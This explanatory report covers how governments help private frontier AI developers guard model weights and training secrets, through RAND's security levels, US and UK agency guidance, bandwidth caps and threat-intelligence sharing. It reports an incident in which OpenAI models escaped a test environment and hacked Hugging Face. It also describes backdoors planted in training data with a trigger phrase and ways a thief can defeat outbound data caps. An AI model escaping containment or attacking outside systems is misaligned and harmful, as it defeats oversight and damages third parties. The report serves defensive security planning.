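# Government security guidance and support for private AI developers

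## What AI developers must protect, and which parts of the job need a government

Government security support for AI developers helps private companies protect advanced AI models from theft and sabotage. It includes public written guidance, warnings about particular attackers, channels for reporting incidents, test attacks by government hackers, background checks on staff and the use of secure buildings. It goes mainly to frontier AI developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the leading edge of capability. Most of them are American, and the agencies that help them usually serve other clients, such as military suppliers and power grid operators. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, to build partnerships with willing AI companies, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in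 the US government*, a survey by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

How much of this help a developer needs depends on what it has to guard, and against whom. The example company is an invented developer with 600 staff, 40 of whom can read the weights of its models. It trains those models in a leased data centre, where the guards and technicians work for someone else. It has no defence contract, which matters because suppliers of the US military, the "defense industrial base", qualify for free security services from the NSA.

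### What a thief or saboteur would go after

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on them because one set of files holds the result of so much spending. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, though the weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

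A thief can also retrain a stolen model until its safeguards are gone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, adds that thieves would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy their models with care. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of frontier models, which fill terabytes of storage, so an unauthorised copy takes time and can show up in network traffic. But a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet around the clock, so the company cannot keep it offline.

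Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods and designs that would help a rival build a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year, so a rival that steals a year's worth of methods gains about as much as it would from nearly tripling its chips. Stolen methods improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights yield a single model that will become outdated. To benefit from the methods, the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use them, or a buyer who has these.

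Some of the most valuable methods are also the shortest to describe. Experts at a workshop in May 2025 told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea like the attention mechanism, which modern language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Most of the 44 lines of attack in their catalogue also apply to weights. The six additions mostly involve watching, listening or asking, and include surveillance inside and outside the building, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in friendly conversation, and using what a former colleague remembers. At the example company, 40 people can read the weights, but perhaps several hundred know the methods or have them on their laptops and in their chat channels.

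Staff are also a target. A foreign intelligence service can bribe, blackmail or seduce an employee, or have its own agent apply for a job. In security, an insider is anyone with legitimate access who steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. The workshop's experts ranked human spying above all other threats to algorithmic secrets.

Training data is a less obvious target for theft, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from brokers, and a thief could do the same. It matters more to a saboteur. Someone who plants doctored examples in the training set might get a deployed model to collect secrets and reveal them when a trigger phrase appears, and security staff at frontier developers already worry about this. A saboteur could also alter the weights or disable a data centre. The two RAND frameworks concentrate on theft and mention these dangers only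 briefly, so meeting their benchmarks does not show that a developer's models are safe from tampering.

A rival can get some of the same benefit without a break-in through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival needs an account with the developer, a very large number of questions and a model of its own to train on the answers. The quality of the resulting imitation depends on all three. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model, including abilities that the developer never offered to customers. Encryption and guarded server rooms don't stop a customer from distilling a model, so the developer also has to check who its customers are, limit their use and look for suspicious patterns. Distillation is not improper in itself, as three US agencies acknowledged in September 2026 when they accused six Chinese companies of misusing accounts and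 proxies to access American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

### Five levels of security

Any assessment of how well a developer protects its weights has to specify the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the operation | One typical measure |
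|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but far more access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
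| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Outside production use, weights sit on a network with no external connection |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of several unpublished software flaws and exploit them one after another.

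The SL4 measure limits how fast data can leave the hardware, so the large size of the weights can help the defender. Over a line that carries one gigabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about half an hour to steal. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes nearly eight months, and the thief has to go unnoticed throughout. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such a limit extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work.

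RAND based the scale on a literature review and interviews with 32 people from government, security firms and AI companies, and offers it as a rough guide rather than a certification standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, others that no system could ever seriously hinder a great power's best effort. The definitions reflect this disagreement, in that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the attacks in its class, while an SL5 system is one that someone "could plausibly" claim can do so. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker can steal a forgotten backup from a poorly guarded server however well the main copy is protected.

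The most contentious issue for the example company would be that 40 people can read its model weights. Some of the experts insisted that no model is secure until that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface eases this dilemma by letting researchers keep experimenting with a model without being able to copy the weights.

### The public record of attacks

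Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of the time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. The Meta leak did not require a break-in because the company had already given the weights to outside researchers.

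Intruders have also come close to the systems that store model weights. In 2010 hackers inside Google's network were able to alter source code, and in 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. Attackers have broken into Microsoft's email systems too. None of these intruders is known to have taken a model, but they all got past the defences of companies that spend far more on security than the example company could.

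In July 2026, OpenAI said that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The models included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to the German broadcaster DW. Hugging Face had already said that an autonomous AI agent carried out the entire attack, and one of its founders had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so skilled. The case fits none of the usual descriptions of attackers. RAND, for example, classifies them by headcount and budget, and an agent of this kind makes both measures less reliable. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. If so, an attack that required ten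 professionals in 2024 may soon require only one.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Most intrusions by well-resourced groups go on for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but if it is right, the lack of public reports should barely reduce suspicion. If an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some state has copied a frontier model, and that one such theft in ten would become public, the lack of reports lowers that estimate only to about 18 per cent. If the observer thinks nine in ten would become public, it lowers the estimate to about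 2 per cent. The lack of reports is very weak evidence about intelligence services, but it is probably stronger evidence about criminals, since a gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself.

### Why a company spends too little on its own

Developers have always had a commercial reason to guard their models, which may well be enough for the lower levels but is not enough for the higher ones. If a foreign service copies the example company's weights, the company still has its model and probably most of its customers. If someone then uses the copy to attack hospital networks, the people harmed may never have bought anything from the company. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality, and a firm that does not bear it has little reason to take it into account.

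Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $400 million, the measure saves it an average of 0.05 × $400 million, or $20 million a year, so the company declines it. If the same theft would also do $2 billion of harm to others, the measure is worth 0.05 × $2.4 billion, or $120 million a year, to society. In general, let *d* be the drop in the chance of theft, *L* the company's own loss and *H* the harm to others. The company will turn down measures that cost between *d* × *L* and *d* × (*L* + *H*), even though society would gain from them. This range widens as models become more dangerous, because *H* grows.

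Competition also discourages developers from adopting the upper security levels. These restrict travel, remote work and conversation between teams, which slows research, so a rival that skips them can release its next model sooner. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly accepted that defending against states would require strong and very costly measures, but differed over whether the protection was worth the cost to a given organisation.

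*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It lists public investment in measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially" among the field's needs. Three of the paper's twelve contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and two of them own part of it. The paper discloses that the firm could profit if governments followed the paper's advice, and independent reviewers checked it with that in mind. The argument for public investment holds without the paper's endorsement because it depends only on who bears the loss.

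Its weak point is *H*, which nobody has measured. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether society loses when general improvements in AI spread to more companies and countries. For a harmless model, the wider damage from theft might be close to zero. The case for public money is strongest for models that can find serious software flaws or help someone make a weapon. Even there, underinvestment alone does not show that the state should provide services. A legal duty to protect the weights, or liability for the damage after a theft, would also push a company to spend more, though neither would help a company that needs something it cannot buy.

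### What governments have that companies lack

An intelligence service may learn that a foreign agency is targeting a developer long before anything appears in the developer's logs. Such threat intelligence, which covers who is attacking, how, and what signs they leave, is often classified, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack governments' access to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concedes that some of it is too sensitive to share because it would expose a source or a method. Agencies could still share what they have learned from running facilities at various levels of security.

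Police and counterintelligence services also have powers that no firm can acquire. They can tap a suspect's phone under a warrant, arrest a spy or recommend expelling a diplomat. The example company may trace an intrusion to a server abroad, but US law forbids it from breaking into that server to see what the thief took.

Companies face a similar gap in hiring. They can call an applicant's references and search court records, but they can't check intelligence files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting among the measures for the upper levels. At the highest level, they want staff to have a security clearance (a government decision that a person may handle classified information) or an equivalent. Vetting is an imperfect way to keep out planted employees, and strict separation between projects can limit what they take if they are hired.

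Governments also have experience of attacking. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the *Washington Post* obtained and RAND cites, and people who plan such operations learn which defences are hardest to get past. That knowledge might explain a disagreement among the experts in the 2026 study. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that a company needs rooms shielded against stray radio signals and sound, while most of those from the intelligence world thought such rooms essential against a state. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that remain secret, or they may be used to budgets that no company has. The example company's security lead would need an adviser with access to the secret record to find out which.

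Secure sites take the longest to obtain. For SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, which means special construction and strict accreditation. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

Governments can be breached too, and their support cannot be relied on to stop a determined state from breaching a developer. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security includes several US intelligence agencies. RAND also cites an official US assessment that foreign services can penetrate and disrupt many kinds of American critical infrastructure, even though the operators have had government support for years.

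### The agencies that recur

No single office holds all of these capabilities. The American entries below follow Horizon's account of June 2026.

| Agency | Job |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified and military networks; its AI Security Center works with AI companies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | Defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure |
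| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), US | Investigates computer intrusions and enforces the laws against them |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers; part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Department of Energy, US | Oversees the national laboratories, with their supercomputers, classified sites and weapons expertise |
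| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | Publishes cybersecurity guidance and helps with serious incidents; part of the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), UK | Advises on physical security, staff vetting and espionage; part of the security service MI5 |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Tests advanced models and studies their risks and safeguards |

The American half of the table may soon be out of date. The Treasury had very little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026, but by June it was setting up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would find and fix software flaws together. By then CISA, which many companies would think to call first, was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff within a year.

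## Choosing and applying the published security guidance

Published guidance is the easiest government help to get, because a company can download it without a contract, clearance or permission. None of the federal documents binds the example company. Its security lead has to work out which of them suit a company that trains its own models, because the agencies wrote most of them for other audiences. The NSA, for example, publishes its AI best practices for national security systems and the defense industrial base, and the company has no part in either.

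In 2026 several US agencies began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), but older documents keep their original titles, so anyone searching for this guidance has to try both sets of names. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), for example, uses the name Super Intelligence Security Center for the NSA's AI Security Center. It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling models that act outside their instructions.

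### Guidelines for anyone who provides an AI system

The broadest document is the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC and the American CISA published on 27 November 2023 with 21 other agencies from around the world. It covers design, development, deployment and operation. According to the NCSC's announcement, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* (Claire W, 2023), its main readers are companies that build a product on a model hosted by an organisation or reached over the internet. It also covers systems built from scratch, so it applies to the example company, though that company isn't the typical reader.

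Most of the advice is general. In guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), the agencies recommend access controls on models, data and training pipelines, in both research and deployment, and separate environments for sensitive code. They also advise developers to compute a cryptographic hash of each weight file as soon as training ends. This short fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. Hashing costs the example company almost nothing and would reveal later tampering with the weights. It does not protect against theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash.

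Two other recommendations need more thought. The agencies want suppliers to meet the same standards as the company, and the example company's landlord employs the guards and technicians at its data centre. The security lead would therefore have to write those standards into the lease, or accept the risk in writing if the landlord refuses. The agencies also recommend offline backups of critical digital resources. Each backup of model weights is another copy that could be stolen, so it needs the same protection as the original.

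The guidelines are voluntary. The NCSC and CISA promised to review them regularly and asked readers how they had applied them, but the Australian edition lists the same date for first publication and last update. The text therefore predates the AI agents that now carry out attacks on their own.

### Two NSA sheets for organisations that use AI

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is much more specific about weights. The NSA issued it in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They recommend limiting access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone. They also recommend keeping the weights in a separate, highly restricted zone and encrypting them, with the keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that stores keys). They say operators should, where feasible, switch off unneeded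 hardware communication features and guard against signals that leak from the equipment.

Two-person control would make insider theft less likely at the example company. Suppose each of the 40 people who can read the weights has a 1 per cent chance, in any year, of working for a foreign service, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. The chance that at least two do is about 6 per cent, and they would also have to work for the same service and get themselves paired. The 1 per cent is invented, but the rule helps at any plausible figure. It helps less against a hacker, who may be able to take over two accounts almost as easily as one.

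The agencies wrote the sheet for organisations that run a model "designed and developed by another entity", so its scope fits a developer poorly. The NSA (2024) said in its press release that the sheet was intended for military suppliers and owners of national security systems. The example company can use the measures, but the sheet does not indicate whether they are strong enough to protect the only copy of an unreleased frontier model. The agencies leave each reader to judge that from its own threat profile.

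NSA's *AI Data Security*, issued in May 2025 with most of the same partners, covers the data used to train and operate AI. It too is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. The agencies recommend signing each dataset digitally, having whoever changes it sign the new version, and recording where data came from in a log that allows additions but no deletions. For the example company, these measures are mainly a defence against sabotage. A planted employee who added doctored examples to the training set would leave a signed entry, or a gap where one should be. But a signature proves only that nobody has altered the data since it was signed, so data that was already poisoned when the company scraped it from the web would still pass a signature check. The agencies therefore advise checking a dataset "as much as possible" before taking it in, though this is hard with web-scale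 data.

### NIST's profile for companies that train models

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published in July 2024, is the finished federal document on protecting models from theft that best fits the example company. Its first audience is producers of AI models, followed by companies that build systems on those models and organisations that buy them. The profile extends NIST's general framework for secure software and is hard to understand without it. Each task has a high, medium or low priority, and the accompanying notes distinguish what a developer *should do* from what it *should consider doing*.

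The difference matters for the 40 people. Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights, as RAND does from SL3 upwards, and suggest that developers also consider preventing all human access. They recommend protecting the weights in proportion to the risk, with measures such as encryption, approval by several people, and air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. They also recommend storing reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately. The profile gives protecting weights high priority, but it doesn't explain how to work out how much protection is proportionate to a given risk.

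NIST produced the profile to carry out a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the profile as final in May 2026. The profile is voluntary, and Booth and colleagues, who wrote it, describe it as a starting point and warn against treating it as a checklist.

NIST's guidance (Booth et al.) covers designing, training and testing models, but not running finished systems. The NSA's sheet covers running systems, but only those that someone else developed. Neither therefore applies when a company serves a model it trained to paying customers, as nearly every frontier developer does. The 2023 guidelines cover both stages in far less detail. The security lead can close the gap by applying the NIST and NSA documents to both stages, though the company would have to judge for itself whether the measures suit it.

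### NIST's unfinished documents

Three other NIST projects might eventually help. The furthest along is a cybersecurity profile for AI, released as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). It covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes its outcomes as flexible enough for organisations with new or mature security programmes. That breadth makes it useful to a hospital or a bank, but probably less useful to a company protecting model weights from a state. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. In mid-November, NIST was still reviewing them, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the new name.

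The second project is a set of control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. The AI overlays were still in development when NIST gave an update at a workshop in January 2026. They might suit the security lead better than the profile does, because an assessor can check the catalogue's controls one by one.

The third project, NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, includes model theft among the risks a developer should manage. NIST released a second public draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. All three projects would be voluntary for private companies. The security lead can use the drafts for ideas but should not build a compliance programme on text that NIST may still rewrite.

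### How long it takes to copy the weights

One way to compare the documents is to ask whether they would lead the company to adopt a particular measure. A cap on outgoing data makes a good test because its effect is easy to calculate. If a file holds *S* bytes and the link carries *B* bits a second, copying it takes

*t* = 8*S* / *B* seconds.

Copying a 1-terabyte weight file, which holds 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second and about 22 hours over a link capped at 100 megabits a second. If a thief starts at six on a Friday evening, the copying on the capped link continues until about four on Saturday afternoon, so someone on the weekend shift has a chance to notice it.

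The cap would hardly affect ordinary business, since 100 megabits a second is enough for about three million tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes a token. It would slow the company's own transfers of a model from the training cluster to the servers that answer customers, which would also take 22 hours. Engineers would want an exception for these transfers, and that exception would be the easiest way for a thief to get the model out, so the company would need to guard it with something like the NSA's two-person rule.

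A cap must also apply to the combined traffic on all routes out. If the weights sit on ten servers, each with its own 100-megabit limit, a thief who controls all ten can copy a tenth of the file from each and finish in a little over two hours. The thief can also compress the weights. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 loses some quality but cuts the file to a quarter of its size, which reduces the copying time under a single 100-megabit limit to about five and a half hours.

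The right cap depends on how quickly the company would notice a theft. The same formula gives *B* = 8*S* / *t*, where *t* is now the time defenders need to notice it. If they need a week, the cap has to be about 13 megabits a second. If they need a year, which is optimistic against the best state hackers, it falls to about 250 kilobits a second. That is some 8,000 tokens a second, enough for about a hundred customers receiving answers at once, which is too little for any popular commercial model. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed sharply about bandwidth limits, and this may be partly because a limit that delays a theft by a day costs a company very little, while one that delays it by a year could close the business.

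None of the finished documents would lead the company to set such a cap, though some come fairly close.

| Document | Written mainly for | Nearest measure to a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidelines, 2023 | Providers of AI systems, many of them built on other firms' models | Controls on the query interface to detect and stop attempts to extract confidential information |
| NSA deployment sheet, 2024 | Organisations running a model that someone else developed | Isolated storage for weights, with unneeded communication hardware switched off |
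| NIST secure development profile, 2024 | Companies that train models, build on them or buy them | Air-gapped environments, and limits on how heavily users draw on a model during development |
| NSA data sheet, 2025 | Organisations that use AI | Encryption and secure storage of datasets |

An air gap is stricter than any cap, but a copy of the model that serves customers cannot be air-gapped. NIST's limits on users would slow someone who queries a model in order to imitate it, but not a thief who has reached the storage servers and doesn't need to query the model. After reading the NSA's advice on isolation, one careful engineer might think of a cap and another might not, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the sheet.

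RAND's 2024 report on model weights does include a hardware limit on outgoing data, as a measure for SL4. The example company would arrive at a cap by following the report only if it had already decided to defend against leading state hacking services. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a more general guide, includes neither the security levels nor a bandwidth figure. It arranges 15 families of controls by stage, from design to operation, and 11 of them, including network segmentation, recur at every stage. General guides tend to leave out measures that make sense only against one class of attacker. The official documents are all general guides, so the missing cap is not simply a sign of official timidity.

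### What the states require

State laws do bind some developers, but they regulate what a company must publish more than how well it must protect its models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, the cybersecurity practices it uses to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It can withhold details that would endanger its security. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer does not follow its own framework.

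New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, as *The Paypers* reported in November 2026. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The New York and California laws also require developers to report incidents.

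None of the three appears to set a security level or specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. A developer could comply with California's law with protections suited to SL2, as long as it described them accurately. The law may even discourage precise promises. If the example company were large enough to qualify and announced a 100-megabit cap, it could be penalised if an engineer lifted the cap for a weekend transfer. A breach would be much harder to prove if the company had written only that it used "appropriate network controls". Audits should help show whether a company keeps its promises, but without an outside benchmark an auditor has little basis for judging whether those promises were adequate.

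### The baseline ordered by NSPM-11

Guidance that the president ordered in June 2026 is the document most likely to be mistaken for a coming federal standard. Section 5(e) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop a joint strategy for managing AI risks, along with guidance on carrying it out. The guidance is to establish "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the defence department, the intelligence community and other agencies that handle national security systems or have a national security role. The definition does not include private developers.

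Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, also treats the baseline as covering national security uses of AI. The memorandum deals with help for willing companies in a separate section, 4(c), which contains no baseline.

The 120 days ran out in October 2026 at the latest, and no baseline was known to have been published by early December. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because four senior White House officials have to review their guidance before publication. Once published, it could reach private developers through contracts, if agencies decide to buy only from companies that follow it. Congress has already ordered security requirements for procurement in a defence law enacted in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* summarises them as covering both the physical and the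 cyber security of AI systems. The example company sells nothing to the military, so neither such contracts nor the law would bind it. It could still adopt the baseline voluntarily, and a customer or insurer might one day ask whether it has.

### What no official document specifies

The existing documents list many security measures but give a developer no way to tell when it has done enough. No published US or joint document specifies how strong an attacker a frontier developer should be able to withstand, for which assets, or how to test whether it can.

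The agencies give the most attention to model weights, but they also list pipelines, source code, datasets and reward models as things to protect. That list covers algorithmic secrets that exist as files. The agencies give almost no guidance on secrets that staff remember or mention in chat channels. The documents also don't rank a developer's assets by how much harm their theft would do, so a company with a limited budget cannot tell from them whether to spend its next million on the weight store or on the research team's laptops.

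The 2023 guidelines and the NSA's deployment sheet both warn that attackers vary in sophistication, and leave each reader to judge its own threats. That is sensible advice for a bank, which has suffered real attacks and can share what it learns with other banks. But it requires a frontier developer to estimate the abilities of foreign intelligence services, which the NSA knows far more about than the developer does.

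The official documents contain no equivalent of RAND's SL1 to SL5. NIST's high, medium and low priorities rank tasks against each other and don't describe how much protection the finished system provides. The only numbered level in the NSA's data sheet, "Security Level 3", is easy to mistake for RAND's SL3, but it refers to an unrelated federal standard for encryption modules. A company could buy storage devices certified to that level and still leave its model weights open to theft by a single employee.

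Congress has ordered guidance that could fill much of this gap. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* describes a provision, enacted on 18 December 2025, that requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by nation states. Apollo Research (2025) notes that the director must also identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems, focusing on the same threats. The NSA's two sheets predate the law, and the practices of October 2026 deal with a different problem, so none of them meets this requirement.

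A House bill from June 2025 shows what fuller guidance might contain. As congress.wiki (2025) summarises it, the NSA's "AI Security Playbook" would have identified weak points in data centres and at leading developers, and the assets that would do the most harm if stolen. It would also have considered when security needs become so high that the government must be heavily involved. The enacted provision allows the NSA to publish its guidance in classified or unclassified form. The example company probably has few cleared staff, so a classified document would be of almost no use to it.

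### Whether officials should write detailed standards

There is a good case for leaving details out of official standards, because they take a long time to write and AI changes in the meantime. NIST was still reviewing comments on its Cyber AI Profile ten months after the comment period closed. During those months, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an attack that few earlier standards would have addressed. Participants at NIST's January 2026 workshop discussed how to keep the profile stable over time, so its drafters are aware of the problem.

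Detailed standards also encourage box-ticking. A company that must show an auditor a 100-megabit cap will install one, but may never check whether ten servers together can get around it. Staff spend time producing evidence for the auditor, and measures that aren't on the list lose their budget. Publishing a figure also helps a thief, who can use it to work out how long the theft must go undetected.

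Some in the industry doubt that much new material is necessary. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and that many of the most important controls are familiar ones such as layered defences, access controls, penetration tests and monitoring. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would have to pay for anything stricter. But he did not oppose standards, and called for more work on refining them. He is largely right that the controls are familiar, as two-person rules and isolated networks are much older than language models. However, the example company most needs help deciding how strongly to apply these controls, and a list of them does not settle that.

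The best reply is that a standard can specify the result and leave the method to the company, so officials don't have to set a figure such as 100 megabits a second. They could require, for example, that copying the largest weight file take ten times as long as the company needed to detect its last authorised test theft. If a test team went unnoticed for six hours, copying would have to take 60 hours, and a 1-terabyte file would need a cap of about 37 megabits a second. If the file later grew to four terabytes, the cap could rise to about 148 megabits a second. Such a rule would not go out of date when models grow or networks get faster, and a company could not satisfy it just by buying equipment.

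The rule would have its own weakness, because it would depend on the quality of the test. A company could hire an unskilled test team, catch it in ten minutes and earn a generous cap. Someone would therefore have to define a serious test. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, and ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Irregular, the testing firm behind part of the paper, sells both red-teaming and assessments, but the rule would need a serious test regardless.

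Even a good test team cannot show how long a real intelligence service would go unnoticed, because the team lacks that service's tools. The NSA is better placed to estimate this than any private firm. It could publish the level of protection it thinks a frontier developer needs and keep its reasons secret. This would give the developer's security lead a target while revealing little to foreign services about what the NSA knows.

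## Obtaining threat intelligence from governments

The NSA sometimes knows what a particular group of hackers is planning, as well as how skilled such groups are in general. For a week, a warning that the group has a certain contractor's login could help the example company more than any published guide. But the warning is initially classified, so the agency has to alter it before giving it to a company where few employees have security clearances.

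### From a secret report to a usable warning

Suppose the NSA is reading the messages of five hackers who work for a foreign intelligence service. One writes that they have the remote login of the firm that maintains the cooling system in the example company's data centre.

Intelligence agencies often collect only a fragment, such as a reference to "the AI firm's cooling people". Privacy rules for US intelligence cover companies as well as citizens, so analysts would normally write "a US company" in the first report and withhold the target's name until an official with a good reason asks for it. If hackers work through a rented server inside the United States, the NSA usually has to leave the server to the FBI, which generally needs a warrant to search it.

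Analysts then have to decide whether the hackers really have the login or are just boasting to each other. They compare the message with other reports and state how confident they are. A warning sent immediately is more likely to be wrong, but waiting for a second report gives the hackers more time.

The agency removes whatever might expose the source, and the warning loses most of its detail as a result. If only five people discussed the cooling firm, they could infer from a warning that names it that someone is reading their messages. Agencies therefore write a less secret version, called a tearline because it used to sit below a line where the reader could tear the page. The example company might learn only that foreign hackers are interested in data centre suppliers, so its security lead would have dozens of contractors to check instead of one.

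The agency also decides with whom the recipient may share the warning. For unclassified information, US agencies commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). TLP:RED restricts a warning to the individuals who receive it, and TLP:AMBER to their organisation and any of its clients who need to know. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a professional community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. At the example company, the landlord employs the data centre's technicians. If the warning were marked amber, the security lead would need the agency's permission before asking the landlord to change the cooling firm's login, because the landlord is a supplier rather than a client.

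Government warnings can also fail to reach the right people. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee about Russian hackers in its network. The call went to the help desk, where a contractor was not sure the caller was really an agent. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that the committee's top officials did not learn of the intrusion for nearly seven months. The example company could reduce this risk by giving the local FBI office a named contact and agreeing on a way to verify calls.

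The effect of these delays depends on what the warning contains. If half of a set of clues goes out of date in a time *h*, the share still useful after a delay *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Suppose assessment takes 10 days, removing details 18, delivery four and the company's response six, a total of 38 days. If the hackers replace half their servers every two weeks, only about 15 per cent of the server addresses in a warning will still be in use after 38 days. If they drop half their methods in a year, a description of those methods will still be about 93 per cent accurate, so an agency that cannot act quickly does better to describe methods.

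Copying a 1-terabyte model takes only about 22 hours, even over a link capped at 100 megabits a second, so a warning that takes weeks to arrive cannot interrupt the theft itself. The intelligence has to concern the attackers' preparations, which may last for months.

### Routes open to a developer

A US developer can receive government intelligence in five main ways, and most of them require some work in advance.

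| Route | What the company receives | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisories | Unclassified reports on attackers, some with lists of addresses to block | Staff to read them and search the company's records |
| FBI contact and victim notification | A call or visit when agents find signs that someone has targeted or breached the company | A contact whom agents can reach at any hour |
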